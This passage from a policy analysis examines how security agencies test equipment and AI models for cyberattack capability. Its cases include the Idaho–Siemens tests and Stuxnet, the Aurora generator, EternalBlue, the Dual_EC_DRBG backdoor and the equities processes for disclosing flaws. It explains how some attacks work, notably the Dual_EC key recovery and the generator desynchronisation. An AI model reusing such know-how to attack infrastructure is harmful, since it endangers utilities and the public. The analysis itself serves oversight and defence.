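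*More Clues to Stuxnet's Origin* (2011) quotes a Times passage saying that the 2008 work gave Idaho National Laboratory "the chance to identify well-hidden holes" in Siemens systems that Stuxnet exploited a year later. The passage describes only an opportunity, and the Times left open whether the laboratory had passed anything on to intelligence agencies.

Siemens replied that the work was part of its routine efforts to protect its products. Idaho confirmed the partnership, calling it one of many, and argued that "the report" did not detail specific flaws that attackers could exploit. That is true of the conference slides but probably not of the final report to Siemens, because the exercise was meant to tell the company about its flaws. Idaho also said it couldn't comment on its classified missions.

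Edwards, who had moved to Homeland Security by then, denied that Idaho had any role in creating Stuxnet, according to an NPR story carried by WHQR. He knew the tests well, but he had an interest in the answer and may not have known what other agencies did with the results. In *New Info on Stuxnet*, a post for the security firm F-Secure, Mikko (2011) noted that the Times offered no direct proof that the United States and Israel created Stuxnet, though anyone could confirm the joint testing from the slides.

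Two years later, researchers at the security company Symantec published evidence that Stuxnet was older than the Idaho tests. They had found an early version of it. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, analyses and dates that version. The table combines the paper's dates with the schedule in the slides.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 November 2005 | Someone registers the servers that Stuxnet 0.5 will contact |
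| 15 November 2007 | Someone submits a sample of Stuxnet 0.5 to a public malware scanner |
| March 2008 | Siemens and the Idaho programme are due to hold their planning meeting |
| 1 July to 15 September 2008 | Planned testing of PCS 7 |
| 15 November 2008 | Idaho's final report to Siemens is due |
| 22 June 2009 | Stuxnet's makers compile version 1.001 |
| March and April 2010 | They compile two more versions |

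The 2005 date is weaker evidence, since someone can register a server before writing the program that uses it. But the 2007 sample existed more than seven months before the Idaho testers were due to start. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes this version's attack as apparently active by late 2007. Infosecurity Magazine's *NY Times*, another retelling of the Times report, dates the start of Stuxnet's development to the 2008 work with Siemens, which can't be right.

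The tests could still have contributed to the later versions, the first of which dates from about seven months after Idaho's report was due. One way to check is to look at the flaws those versions used. McDonald and colleagues list eight flaws across the four versions they compared. Six were in Microsoft Windows, which anyone could study without Siemens's help. The seventh was in Step 7, the software engineers use to program Siemens controllers, and the 2007 version already exploited it.

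The remaining flaw is a default password in WinCC, the Siemens software for operators' screens. Three of the four versions of Stuxnet used it, evidently the later ones, because the 2007 version spread only through Step 7 files. Idaho's testers might well have noticed the password, because WinCC is part of PCS 7 and the slides list unchangeable default passwords among the common findings of earlier assessments. But a capable attacker with a copy of WinCC could also have found it.

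The later versions attacked Natanz by changing the speed of the centrifuges instead of closing valves. The 2007 version already used Step 7 to plant its own code in the controllers, much as the later versions did, so this method doesn't show that Stuxnet drew on Idaho's work on the engineering station, though the connection may look suspicious. The 2007 version also recorded normal signals to replay during the attack. It recognised labels that matched the plant's equipment and was written for groups of up to 164 centrifuges. Testers working on a PCS 7 system shipped from Germany to Idaho Falls had no obvious way to learn these details about Natanz.

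Siemens and Idaho tested PCS 7 together, and Stuxnet already existed by then. Both facts are well documented. Three other claims are inferences: that Idaho's findings reached Stuxnet's makers, that the findings included something the makers didn't already know, and that the makers used it. Even if each claim had a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be only one in eight. NPR reported in a 2011 story on KAZU that US officials were "certainly aware" of the weaknesses Stuxnet exploited. Even if they were, that isn't evidence that anyone told the attackers about them.

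Idaho's summary reports can't settle whether the laboratory's tests contributed to Stuxnet, partly because they don't identify whose equipment it tested before 2008. The final report on PCS 7 would help more. If it didn't mention the WinCC password, that would eliminate the most likely contribution.

The suspicion was awkward for Siemens even without proof. In April 2011, the head of an Iranian defence agency accused the company of giving Israel and the United States information about the software at Iran's industrial sites, and said Iran should seek damages (UPI, 2011). The Idaho laboratory also used its knowledge of Siemens equipment for defence. It analysed Stuxnet after the virus came to light, according to International Business Times' *Idaho laboratory analyzed Stuxnet computer virus*.

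### The Aurora generator

Aurora was a demonstration rather than a search for flaws in one company's product. In 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory used computer commands to disconnect a large generator from the grid and reconnect it when the two were out of step. Reconnecting wrenched the generator's shaft back into step with the grid, and several repetitions wrecked the machine. KAZU's story calls this the first demonstration that commands alone could destroy industrial equipment.

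Operators heard about the danger before the public did. NRC's *Web Package for FOIA/PA-2013-0102* (2013), an index of Aurora records, lists a memo of 1 June 2007 from NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association, to the chief nuclear officers of power reactors and fuel plants. In it, NEI called them to a special meeting on 13 June and asked for "mandatory" attendance. CNN broadcast a video of the smoking generator that September. The video proved that the attack worked but gave little information about how to carry it out.

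The documents released in 2014 were more detailed. In May of that year, Ainslie's *Operation Aurora* (2014) asked the Department of Homeland Security for records about a hacking campaign against Google and other companies, which happened to share a name with the generator test. The request described the hackers and covered June 2009 to January 2012, but the department sent documents about the generator instead. SecurityWeek's *DHS Mistakenly Releases 840-pages of Critical Infrastructure Documents Via Mishandled FOIA Request* reported that some of them identified potentially vulnerable points in US infrastructure.

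Control Global's *Aurora and DHS*, which is strongly critical of the department, says the vast majority of the pages were of little interest but several were sensitive. The documents had never been classified, although the article describes the mistake as "declassifying" them. They had been labelled "For Official Use Only", which is used for protected unclassified information. Perry Pederson, a former director of the programme that sponsored the Siemens tests, discussed the possible consequences in Federal News Network's *Perry Pederson, Co-Founder & Managing Principal, Langner Group* (2015), whose introduction calls the release a "huge mistake".

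There appears to be no public report of an attacker destroying a generator this way, either after the video or after the 2014 release. This is mildly reassuring, but if such attacks happened once every four years on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the 12 years since the release, so the record can't rule out a modest risk. Some operators may also have installed protection after the 2007 warnings, in which case the warnings partly explain the lack of attacks. Attackers who used the documents only to plan would not appear in the record.

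### Dillon Beresford's postponed talk

Whatever Idaho's role in Stuxnet, researchers outside the national laboratories could find serious flaws in Siemens controllers. In May 2011, Dillon Beresford of NSS Labs, a private security-testing company, was about to present several at a conference in Dallas. In the abstract for their talk, quoted in eWeek's *Siemens, DHS Ask Researcher to Cancel SCADA Vulnerabilities Talk*, he and a colleague promised to show how attackers could get into heavily fortified facilities "without the backing of a nation state".

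Beresford withdrew from the talk at the last minute. Dark Reading's *Researchers Decide Not To Give SCADA Vulnerability Talk* (2011) reported that he had spoken with Siemens and ICS-CERT, the Homeland Security team for industrial systems, and was worried about the risk to human life. He said the department "in no way tried to censor" him. In *SCADA Security Vulnerability*, Peterson (2011) found it hard to believe that Beresford had only just understood how serious his discoveries were.

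Siemens played down the flaws, saying Beresford had worked under special laboratory conditions with unlimited access to protocols and controllers, according to iTnews' *Researcher, Siemens lock horns over Scada exploits*. NSS Labs answered that an attacker could exploit the flaws remotely under typical network conditions. Siemens' objection is fair for any laboratory test, including tests of AI, but the company could have supported it by saying which ordinary precautions would have stopped Beresford.

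The two sides also disagreed about warning customers. In iTnews' *Security firm finds Siemens industrial systems flaw*, NSS Labs chief executive Rick Moy complained that Siemens had not been proactive in telling customers.

By June, Peterson (2011) argued that the intervention had backfired by turning a small or moderate story into a "cause célèbre". Beresford still presented his Siemens findings that summer, after working with the company and the government, as ICS-CERT (2011) reported in its July–August newsletter, so the delay was a few months at most. Siemens listened to him partly because he was free to publish, and a laboratory that has signed a confidentiality agreement has given up much of that leverage.

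### What these cases imply for AI tests

Today's AI tests use similar agreements, and the developer of the model takes a risk like the one Siemens took. A promise not to publish a finding doesn't prevent a laboratory from sharing it with an intelligence agency. A developer that lends a model, or a manufacturer that lends a controller, should ask which other agencies may see the results and whether they may use them for attacks. Nobody has shown that such sharing happened in the Siemens case, so outsiders shouldn't assume that it happens, but a laboratory that can't discuss its classified work can't fully rule it out either.

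An AI test can also produce tools that are more reusable than the flaws it finds. Suppose engineers build a scaffold that lets a model take over a replica water plant, and an agency then borrows it for its own operations. Even if the manufacturer fixes every flaw the test exposed, the scaffold may still work on another company's equipment. Developers therefore have reason to ask who keeps the tools and logs, as well as who learns about the flaws.

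Pooling results, as Idaho's reports do, is a reasonable way to publish weaknesses in equipment but a poor way to publish AI scores. If a laboratory gave four models ten attempts each at a pump controller, and the newest succeeded six times while the others always failed, the pooled success rate would be 15%, but a utility would want to know that the newest model's rate was 60%. The laboratory could leave out the models' names but should at least separate the results by date.

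The Aurora test provides some support for publishing scores while withholding the logs, though less than it would have ten years ago. Someone who saw the video in 2007 would have needed considerable knowledge of electrical engineering to reproduce the attack, and an AI model might now supply some of that knowledge.

Clearing a laboratory of suspicion may also become harder. Symantec's dates were informative because Stuxnet took years to develop, so a sample from 2007 could not have come from tests in 2008. Forescout's researchers needed only hours to adapt an exploit with Claude. If an AI test and a real attack on the same controller happened a month apart, the dates alone would not show whether one had led to the other. Laboratories could help resolve such disputes by publishing what they tested and when, as Edwards and Stauffer did for PCS 7 without revealing any flaws. They would also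 need to keep a private record of who received the results, for an investigator with security clearance to check.

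## Security agencies that both attack and defend

The NSA breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence, and it also advises American organisations on keeping intruders out. GCHQ does both jobs for the UK, with the NCSC as its defensive arm. Each agency could therefore use the results of an AI test for either spying or defence. If a model finds a new way into a pump controller, the agency's defenders will want the manufacturer to fix the flaw, while colleagues who spy on foreign infrastructure may prefer to leave it unfixed.

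An agency that both attacks and defends has a conflict of interest that could distort its tests of AI. It might save a flaw found in testing for its own attacks, classify the score, or choose tasks that resemble its own operations. A developer that suspected any of this might give the agency a weaker model to test. Nobody has publicly shown that this has happened in a test of AI on industrial equipment, so most of the evidence comes from cases about software flaws and encryption.

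### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows file sharing. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole a set of NSA tools and advertised them by name. *The GCHQ's Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (Weaver, 2019) reports that the NSA responded by telling Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a patch before the group published the tools.

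The patch came out on 14 March 2017, and the exploit became public a month later. On 12 May, hackers whom the US and UK governments linked to North Korea used the exploit to spread WannaCry, a worm that locked computers in British hospitals and stopped production at several Renault factories. NotPetya, a more destructive Russian attack, used the same exploit in June.

Weaver thinks an agency should keep a flaw secret while no one else knows about it, and disclose it at the first sign that someone else does. The NSA did roughly that with EternalBlue, but WannaCry still spread because many organisations hadn't installed the patch in the 59 days since its release. The policy suits industrial equipment even less. If plants shut down for patching once a year, only about 16% would have installed the patch in that time. The policy also depends on the agency noticing that a flaw has been stolen,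 which it may not do if the thieves don't publicise the theft.

### The weakened random-number standard

Encryption depends on secret numbers that an eavesdropper can't guess. In 2006 NIST published a standard with several methods for generating them, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted.

The method uses two published points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Points on such a curve can be added together, and sQ means Q added to itself s times. At each step the generator has a secret number s. Most of the x-coordinate of sQ becomes the output, and the x-coordinate of sP becomes the next secret number. Someone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can predict all later output. They recover sQ from the output by trying about 65,000 values for the missing bits, then multiply it by d. Since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, this gives them sP, whose x-coordinate is the next secret number.

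Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose P and Q could know d, but they couldn't tell whether anyone did. In September 2013 the New York Times reported, citing documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately put a weakness in the standard. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later removed it.

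Someone else apparently took advantage of it. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used the same generator. Intruders had replaced Q with their own point, probably to read encrypted traffic.

This precedent is more troubling for AI testing than EternalBlue because the NSA was acting as a technical adviser to NIST, the civilian agency that now contains CAISI, and NIST relied on its expertise. Outsiders could read the standard and warned about it within about a year, but they can't read the NSA's AI benchmark.

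### How the US decides whether to keep a flaw

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the US government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying, law enforcement or military use. It dates from 2010 and stayed secret until 2014. Agencies largely ignored it for the first three years, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Michael Daniel, a former White House adviser, told the publication that only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and was doing so internally. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the government released the current charter in November 2017, amid concern about the hacking tools it had lost.

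Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board: Defense (including the NSA and Cyber Command), the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy, Commerce and the White House budget office. A National Security Council official chairs it, and the NSA runs its secretariat. Utilities and equipment makers are not members. Energy, which contains the national laboratories, and Commerce, which contains CAISI, could speak for them.

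The agency that has the flaw submits it with a recommendation. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other members, who have five business days to respond, and the board votes if they can't agree. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency should normally tell the manufacturer within seven business days. If the board decides to withhold it, the board reviews the flaw again after a year, or sooner if the government learns that someone else is exploiting it.

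The charter's criteria fall into four groups:

- **Defence:** how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and whether users would install a patch or could protect themselves another way
- **Operations:** how useful the flaw is for intelligence, law enforcement or military work
- **Business:** how disclosure would affect the government's relations with industry
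- **Diplomacy:** how it would affect relations with other countries

When the board considers whether an old pump controller can be patched, it could lean towards secrecy, but considering other protection should move it back towards disclosure, since a utility can put a firewall in front of the controller. The board may also struggle to judge how many plants are at risk. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even Microsoft finds this hard, because other companies build its code into equipment for critical infrastructure.

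Some flaws never reach the board. Zero Day reports that the process exempts flaws an agency buys under a nondisclosure agreement or gets from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding, although the agency must tell the board's chair about them. The 2017 charter states more broadly that agreements with private partners can restrict what the government discloses.

Suppose a developer lends the NSA an unreleased model, and the model finds a flaw in another company's relay. OpenAI's contracts with private assessors treat any output from an unreleased model as confidential. If an agreement with the NSA did the same, the agency could argue that it wasn't free to disclose the flaw, and the relay's manufacturer, which isn't a party to the agreement, wouldn't be told. There is no public report of this happening. Most developers would probably agree to let the manufacturer know, and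 the agreement could require it. The White House framework may contain such a requirement, but it is unpublished.

The charter also excludes devices that lack security features by design. If a model's attack showed an agency that a controller obeys commands from anyone, the agency wouldn't have to submit that finding for review. The exclusion may do little harm, since such weaknesses are often already public. The process covers only flaws, and no equivalent board considers whether to publish a model's success rate or a scaffold that makes the model better at attacking.

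### What the published count reveals

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions, and the other ten were flaws from earlier years that the review board had reconsidered. The intelligence agencies don't collect figures on how many of the 39 were later patched.

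The page does not give the number of flaws withheld. Officials have previously said that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. If that rate held for new submissions in 2023, the 29 disclosures came from about 32 flaws, and the board kept about three. If the rate was 50%, it kept 29. The ten older flaws are weak evidence of the rate. At three a year, the board would have needed more than three years to accumulate ten, so either it was clearing a backlog or it had been withholding more than three a year.

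According to *Zero Day*, the law requires these counts from 2018 onwards, but only the 2023 count was available in early 2025. No later count appears to be public. The reporting duty is the only part of the process that Congress has put into law. An administration can change the rest, provided it notifies the intelligence committees.

The page gives only these totals, with no details of the products or who found the flaws. Readers can't tell whether any of the 39 were in industrial equipment or, more important by 2026, how many flaws AI had found.

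### The British version

GCHQ and the NCSC (2018) published their own process a year after the Americans, and acknowledged that they don't disclose every flaw they find. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which independently oversees British surveillance, describes the process's three layers in its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. A technical panel of experts from the intelligence agencies considers the flaw, an Equity Board decides harder cases, and an oversight committee checks that the system works.

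| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Stated default | Disclose | Disclose |
| Who decides | Board from ten departments and agencies | Mostly intelligence officials, with other departments "as required" |
| Who leads | National Security Council official; NSA secretariat | Usually an NCSC official; NCSC's chief executive chairs the oversight committee |
| Review of withheld flaws | Every year | Within a year |
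| Oversight | Reports to congressional committees | IPCO |
| Published count | 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023 | Apparently none |

The British process gives its defenders more formal power because the head of the NCSC is at the top of it, though he still answers to the director of GCHQ. Membership is narrower than in the US. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, objected in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that the decision-makers came almost exclusively from intelligence. SecurityWeek similarly complained that neither country lets anyone outside government take part.

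British oversight is stronger. IPCO visited GCHQ twice in 2019 to examine the process, sat in on a board meeting and recommended changes to how decisions were made. GCHQ's director had invited IPCO to begin this work and could presumably have withdrawn the invitation. According to IPCO's *The Equities Process*, regulations have given the role a basis in law since December 2022.

Bailiwick Express lists four reasons for keeping a flaw secret: there is no way to fix it, the manufacturer no longer supports the product, the product is too poorly designed ever to be secure, or there is an intelligence need that nothing else can meet. These reasons matter for waterworks because the first three describe many old controllers. GCHQ could therefore keep a controller flaw secret without wanting to use it, sincerely believing that disclosure would only help attackers. IT Pro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing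 cyber threats from global community* says the criteria also include looking for ways to mitigate the flaw, so a panel that took this seriously should often privately advise operators to isolate the controller.

One encouraging example is NCSC's 2019 disclosure to Microsoft of BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that let an attacker take complete control of a computer without a password. Microsoft considered it so serious that it patched Windows XP, a version it had stopped supporting. GCHQ could have cited the lack of support as a reason to say nothing. Weaver notes that GCHQ may have disclosed the flaw as soon as it found it, used it before disclosing it, or caught an adversary using it. He thinks GCHQ deserves credit in all three cases, but only the first would show the agency giving up a powerful weapon it had never used.

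### The cryptography pause of 2026

In early December 2026, news organisations reported that the NSA had already asked AI companies to pause research on breaking encryption. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. One source said that Anthropic had been waiting since October and that Google's work had almost stopped in November. VandeHei also reports the request but found it unclear whether every company had complied.

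On 2 December the NSA warned the public that some widely used encryption was weaker than experts had believed, and urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the post-quantum standards were unaffected. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. The statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, though it doesn't mention a pause.

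The NSA is considering further measures, according to Geo News, including security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography, limits on what commercial users can do, and a "first look" for the agency at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters couldn't establish whether the measures would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

So far the NSA has behaved mostly as a defender would. It warned the public within months, told organisations what to do, and did so sooner than the companies expected, according to VandeHei. An agency that only wanted to read other people's messages would have kept quiet. But the pause would also suit a code-breaking agency, particularly if its own mathematicians kept working while the companies stopped. It is not public whether they did, or whether the weaknesses went through the equities process. The first-look proposal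 is more worrying than the pause, because it would let the NSA learn of every later discovery before anyone outside the company could warn the public.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One source said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If both are right, the delay used up about two-thirds of the lead.

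### Evidence for each kind of distortion

Keeping a flaw secret leaves plants exposed and can also make a test score misleading. In the invented test on Eastmere Power's substation, the model succeeded in six of 20 attempts, and four of those relied on an unknown flaw in a relay. An agency that wanted to keep the flaw might leave out those four and report two successes in 20, so a utility would think the success rate was 10% instead of 30%. EternalBlue and the ten flaws disclosed late in 2023 prove that US agencies do keep flaws, but no public evidence connects any of these flaws to an AI test. An inspector with clearance could check whether an agency had kept flaws found in a test by comparing the flaws and dates in the test logs with the reports that manufacturers received.

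If an agency classified a result because it wanted to use the capability itself, this would be harder to detect, since it might be legal. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to protect intelligence methods, and a model that can quietly take over relays could become one. The US government publishes scores for Chinese open-weight models and mostly withholds those for the best American ones, some of which the NSA itself uses. Agencies may be protecting capabilities they want to use, but developers' demands for confidentiality explain this pattern at least as well. It would be much better evidence if an agency published a model's successes against controllers that only American utilities use but classified similar successes against controllers common in China or Iran, because protecting Americans could hardly be the reason.

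An agency's choice of tests is likely to be biased even if everyone involved is honest, because people test for what they know. Intelligence services usually want to get into a network and stay there unnoticed. The attackers who stopped the pump in Braham, Minnesota, didn't need to stay unnoticed for long. Suppose 80 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark require stealth, and a clumsy model fails all of those but passes the other 20. Its score of 20% would look reassuring, but the model could still be good enough to attack a small waterworks where nobody watches the network. The NSA's tasks are secret, so there is no direct evidence of this bias. A reviewer could check for it by sorting the tasks by type of attacker and comparing the proportions with real incidents. Successful attacks using a model that had scored low would also be strong evidence of bias.

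Developers have some reason to distrust a tester that is also a spy agency, since it might use their model for operations or learn enough to steal the next one. Anthropic's reported decision to withhold a model from AISI is weak evidence of such distrust, because its motive is unknown and AISI isn't an intelligence agency. The cryptography case is evidence against it, since both companies promptly took findings to the government that they must have known would interest the NSA. How companies behave from now on will be more informative, because they may start reporting later or looking less hard if they have to stop work each time they report a dangerous discovery. A developer might also give the NSA a weaker version of a model, which could show up as a clearly lower score than AISI recorded for that model on the same range, with the same tools and computing budget.

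### The case for keeping both jobs together

People who break into networks for a living know which defences stop them. A tester without that experience may build a test range full of obstacles that no real attacker would bother with, or give the model poor tools and conclude that it is harmless. VandeHei probably exaggerates when he calls the NSA the only federal agency able to red-team the top models, but few others have as many people who do this work.

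Ian Levy, then NCSC's technical director, made a stronger argument in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. If NCSC were separate from GCHQ, he said, the rest of the intelligence community would still look for flaws, but NCSC would be less likely to see them or influence what happened to them. A split would also divide a small pool of specialists. An agency with ten people who understand both relays and hacking might be able to run one good test at a time, but if they were split evenly between two agencies, neither might be able to run any.

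The NSA has disclosed valuable flaws that it could have kept for its own attacks. In January 2020, it publicly took credit for reporting a Windows flaw that would have let attackers pass off malicious software as trustworthy. This is evidence that an agency with both roles can behave properly, but it is little help in judging whether combining the roles is beneficial, since a purely defensive agency would also have disclosed the flaw.

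An agency's expertise is a convincing reason to have it help design a test, but not to let it decide which results to release. AISI had NCSC review the design of Zero Energy, then ran the test and published the scores itself. This drew on some of GCHQ's expertise without giving GCHQ control of the results or requiring it to be broken up.

The US came closer to a split in 2013. After the Snowden leaks, President Obama appointed a five-member review group that included Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, and Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA. *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, the group's report, made 46 recommendations. It recommended that the NSA concentrate on foreign intelligence and that its defensive branch, the Information Assurance Directorate, become a separate agency within the Defense Department. It also recommended that different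 people run the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. The report said the government should do nothing to undermine encryption standards and should generally get unknown flaws patched, with rare and temporary exceptions for important intelligence work.

Obama rejected the main structural changes. Before publishing the report, the White House announced that one officer would continue to lead both the NSA and Cyber Command, and the defensive branch stayed inside the NSA. In 2016 the NSA did the opposite of what the report recommended and merged that branch with its spying arm. In 2019 it created a new Cybersecurity Directorate, also inside the agency. The recommendation on flaws had more effect. In 2014 the White House revived the neglected equities process under the National Security Council.

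The NSA's 2016 merger could have tested the case for combining attack and defense. If working more closely with the hackers helped the defenders, the agency should have found and disclosed more flaws after the merger than before it. But Congress requires disclosure counts only from 2018, so even full compliance with the law would provide no pre-merger figures for comparison.

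## Who can review a classified assessment

Unlike the public, some people outside the testing agency can check a classified test, because they have security clearances or a legal right to the agency's records. To do this well, they need access to the records, the skill to understand them, a way to make the agency cooperate, and freedom to tell the public what they concluded, and no existing body has all four.

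| Reviewer | Access to secret material | Technical skill | Power to compel | What it can tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | Broad | Limited; small staffs | Subpoenas, influence over budgets | Unclassified reports; overriding the president on secrets takes a vote of the full chamber |
| Inspectors general | Nearly everything in their own agency | Trained auditors, some technical | Can demand documents | Unclassified summaries |
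| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Good, but weaker for intelligence | Engineers and data scientists | Can sue most agencies for records | Public versions of restricted reports |
| JASON | Whatever the sponsor shares | Very strong in science | None | Whatever the sponsor releases |
| National Academies | Whatever the sponsor shares | Can recruit leading specialists | None | A public version, after security review |
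| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | GCHQ's secrets, unless a minister refuses | Limited; small staff | Can require information, subject to that refusal | Reports, minus passages the prime minister removes |
| House of Commons select committees | No right to secrets | Varies; can hire advisers | Can summon witnesses, but rarely force them | Nearly everything they learn |

### Congress and its auditors

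By law, US intelligence agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, so the committees could demand the complete logs of the NSA's benchmark. They would have more trouble interpreting the logs, because Congress closed its technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. Members who can't interpret the logs themselves have to rely on the agency's explanation.

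Fortune (2026) reported that Mark Warner, the Senate committee's vice chairman, welcomed Trump's June order. He had better access than almost anyone outside the executive branch, but the public couldn't check his disputed remark about Mythos. A short written record of the exercise would have given him a specific document to ask the NSA to declassify.

No single congressional committee oversees all the testing. The intelligence and armed services committees oversee the NSA, while other committees oversee CISA, the Treasury, the national laboratories and CAISI. If the NSA tested a model on a laboratory's replica substation, the senators who knew about the test might lack the knowledge of substations that senators on other committees have.

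An inspector general works inside an agency and investigates it. The NSA's inspector general can examine records that few outsiders see, and is probably the best placed of these reviewers to check that a reported score matches the logs. The office also publishes an unclassified report twice a year. But inspectors general mostly check whether an agency followed its rules, and an agency can do that and still run a badly designed test. Their jobs are also less secure than they once seemed. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's.

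The GAO audits federal programmes for Congress. Its 2018 report on the cybersecurity of American weapons is a good model for reporting on secret tests. Between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers found serious flaws in nearly all the weapons under development that they tested. In one case, two testers got into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. The GAO published these facts without naming the weapons. It could publish success rates from the NSA's benchmark in the same way.

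The GAO might have trouble getting the records. It can sue most agencies that refuse to hand over records, but not for records of activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence. The benchmark is arguably a defensive project, since its stated purpose is to protect infrastructure, but the president could still designate it as foreign intelligence.

### The British committees

The Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members drawn from both houses of Parliament, oversees GCHQ and therefore the NCSC. The prime minister can remove passages from its reports and decides when to publish them. The committee gave Boris Johnson its report on Russia in October 2019, but the public didn't see it until July 2020, after an election and a long wait for Parliament to appoint a new committee.

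AISI belongs to an ordinary department and does not appear to be within that committee's remit, but the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee can question AISI's leaders in public. A member could ask where the seven failed attempts on Cooling Tower stopped, and any refusal to answer would be on the record.

Neither committee is well placed to review a test that AISI and the NCSC run together. The science committee has no right to the NCSC's secret material, and the intelligence committee may not be able to demand AISI's. The committees could coordinate, but the members with clearances couldn't tell the others anything classified.

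### The power grid study

Governments also ask outside scientists to review secret work. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, has advised US agencies since 1960. It can't examine an agency that hasn't asked, and it depends on sponsors for money. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract with the group, and the National Nuclear Security Administration took over as its sponsor.

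The National Academies are private nonprofit institutions that advise the government under a congressional charter. They have twice reviewed the security of energy infrastructure under secrecy rules, with very different results.

In 2004 a National Research Council committee began a study of terrorism and the power grid for the Department of Homeland Security. Its 18 members came from universities, power companies, an insurance broker and elsewhere. The committee's report, *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012), covers attacks on the grid's sensors, communications and controls, among other subjects. According to the report, the committee gathered information from public sources and was deliberately vague about some weaknesses, so as not to give terrorists a "cookbook".

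The authors finished the report in autumn 2007 and hoped to publish it by the end of the year. Their contract required a security review by Homeland Security, and in August 2008 the department classified the entire report. The Council, the Academies' operating arm, believed the report contained nothing restricted and asked for the guidance behind the decision. The department didn't provide it, which made it hard for the authors to know what to cut. In August 2010 the Council formally requested another review, and two years later the department cleared everything except several pages.

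The public got the report on 14 November 2012, five years after it was finished. Other reports had already reached its general conclusion, that the grid is easily disrupted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Academy Report on Electric Grid Withheld for Five Years* (2012). By then Homeland Security had reviewed its 74 classification guides, cancelled 16 and found 157 topics that no longer needed to be secret. Some of its old rules were evidently too broad, but they may not have covered the grid report.

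The secret version helped Homeland Security focus its research on a replacement transformer that crews could install quickly after an attack. But private companies own more than 90% of the US grid, and most of them couldn't read the report. Several committee members worked for power companies or their trade association, and the classification would have stopped them from sharing their own conclusions with colleagues.

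Control Global's *The National Research Council report on Terrorism and the Electric Grid* calls the study a comprehensive account of what people knew before 2007. By the time the study came out, researchers had discovered Stuxnet, and Project Basecamp had published flaws in controllers. The Academies' leaders still considered the main findings highly relevant, which is plausible for findings about transformers, since transformers last for decades.

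### The spent fuel study

Nuclear plants keep used fuel in pools of water and later move some of it to dry casks. Critics argued that if an attack drained a densely packed pool, the fuel's metal cladding could overheat and catch fire. Congress asked the National Academies to deliver a classified report on the danger within six months, plus an unclassified summary for the public. They delivered the classified report in July 2004.

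The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulated the plants in this study, helped pay for the work and supplied some of the attack scenarios. It also reviewed the public version before release and objected to the drafts.

On 14 March 2005, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2005) told Congress that it agreed with many of the panel's points but considered some scenarios "unreasonable". It said the panel lacked a sound technical basis for finding that it would be prudent to move fuel into dry casks earlier. It also said the drafts of the public version were unfit for release. The public could therefore read the regulator's criticism but not the study. NEI Magazine reported that the study's director called the criticism "an incomplete and less-than-accurate characterisation" of the findings.

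The Academies released the public version on 6 April, about nine months after the classified one. Congresswoman Nita Lowey (2005), who had pressed for its release, blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's objections for the delay. The commission's *NRC-NAS REACH AGREEMENT ON SPENT FUEL PUBLIC REPORT* (2005) presented the release as the result of cooperation.

The public version was fairly complete. The National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006) says that it keeps every finding and recommendation, some slightly reworded, and omits details that terrorists could use. A month after the release, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2005) told Lowey that the public text contained "the vast majority" of what the Academies had sent it for review. The two organisations had argued about the text for months, so their agreement that little was missing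 is better evidence than either one's word alone. It also suggests that the disputed passages were a small part of the document, and that the delay kept little information secret.

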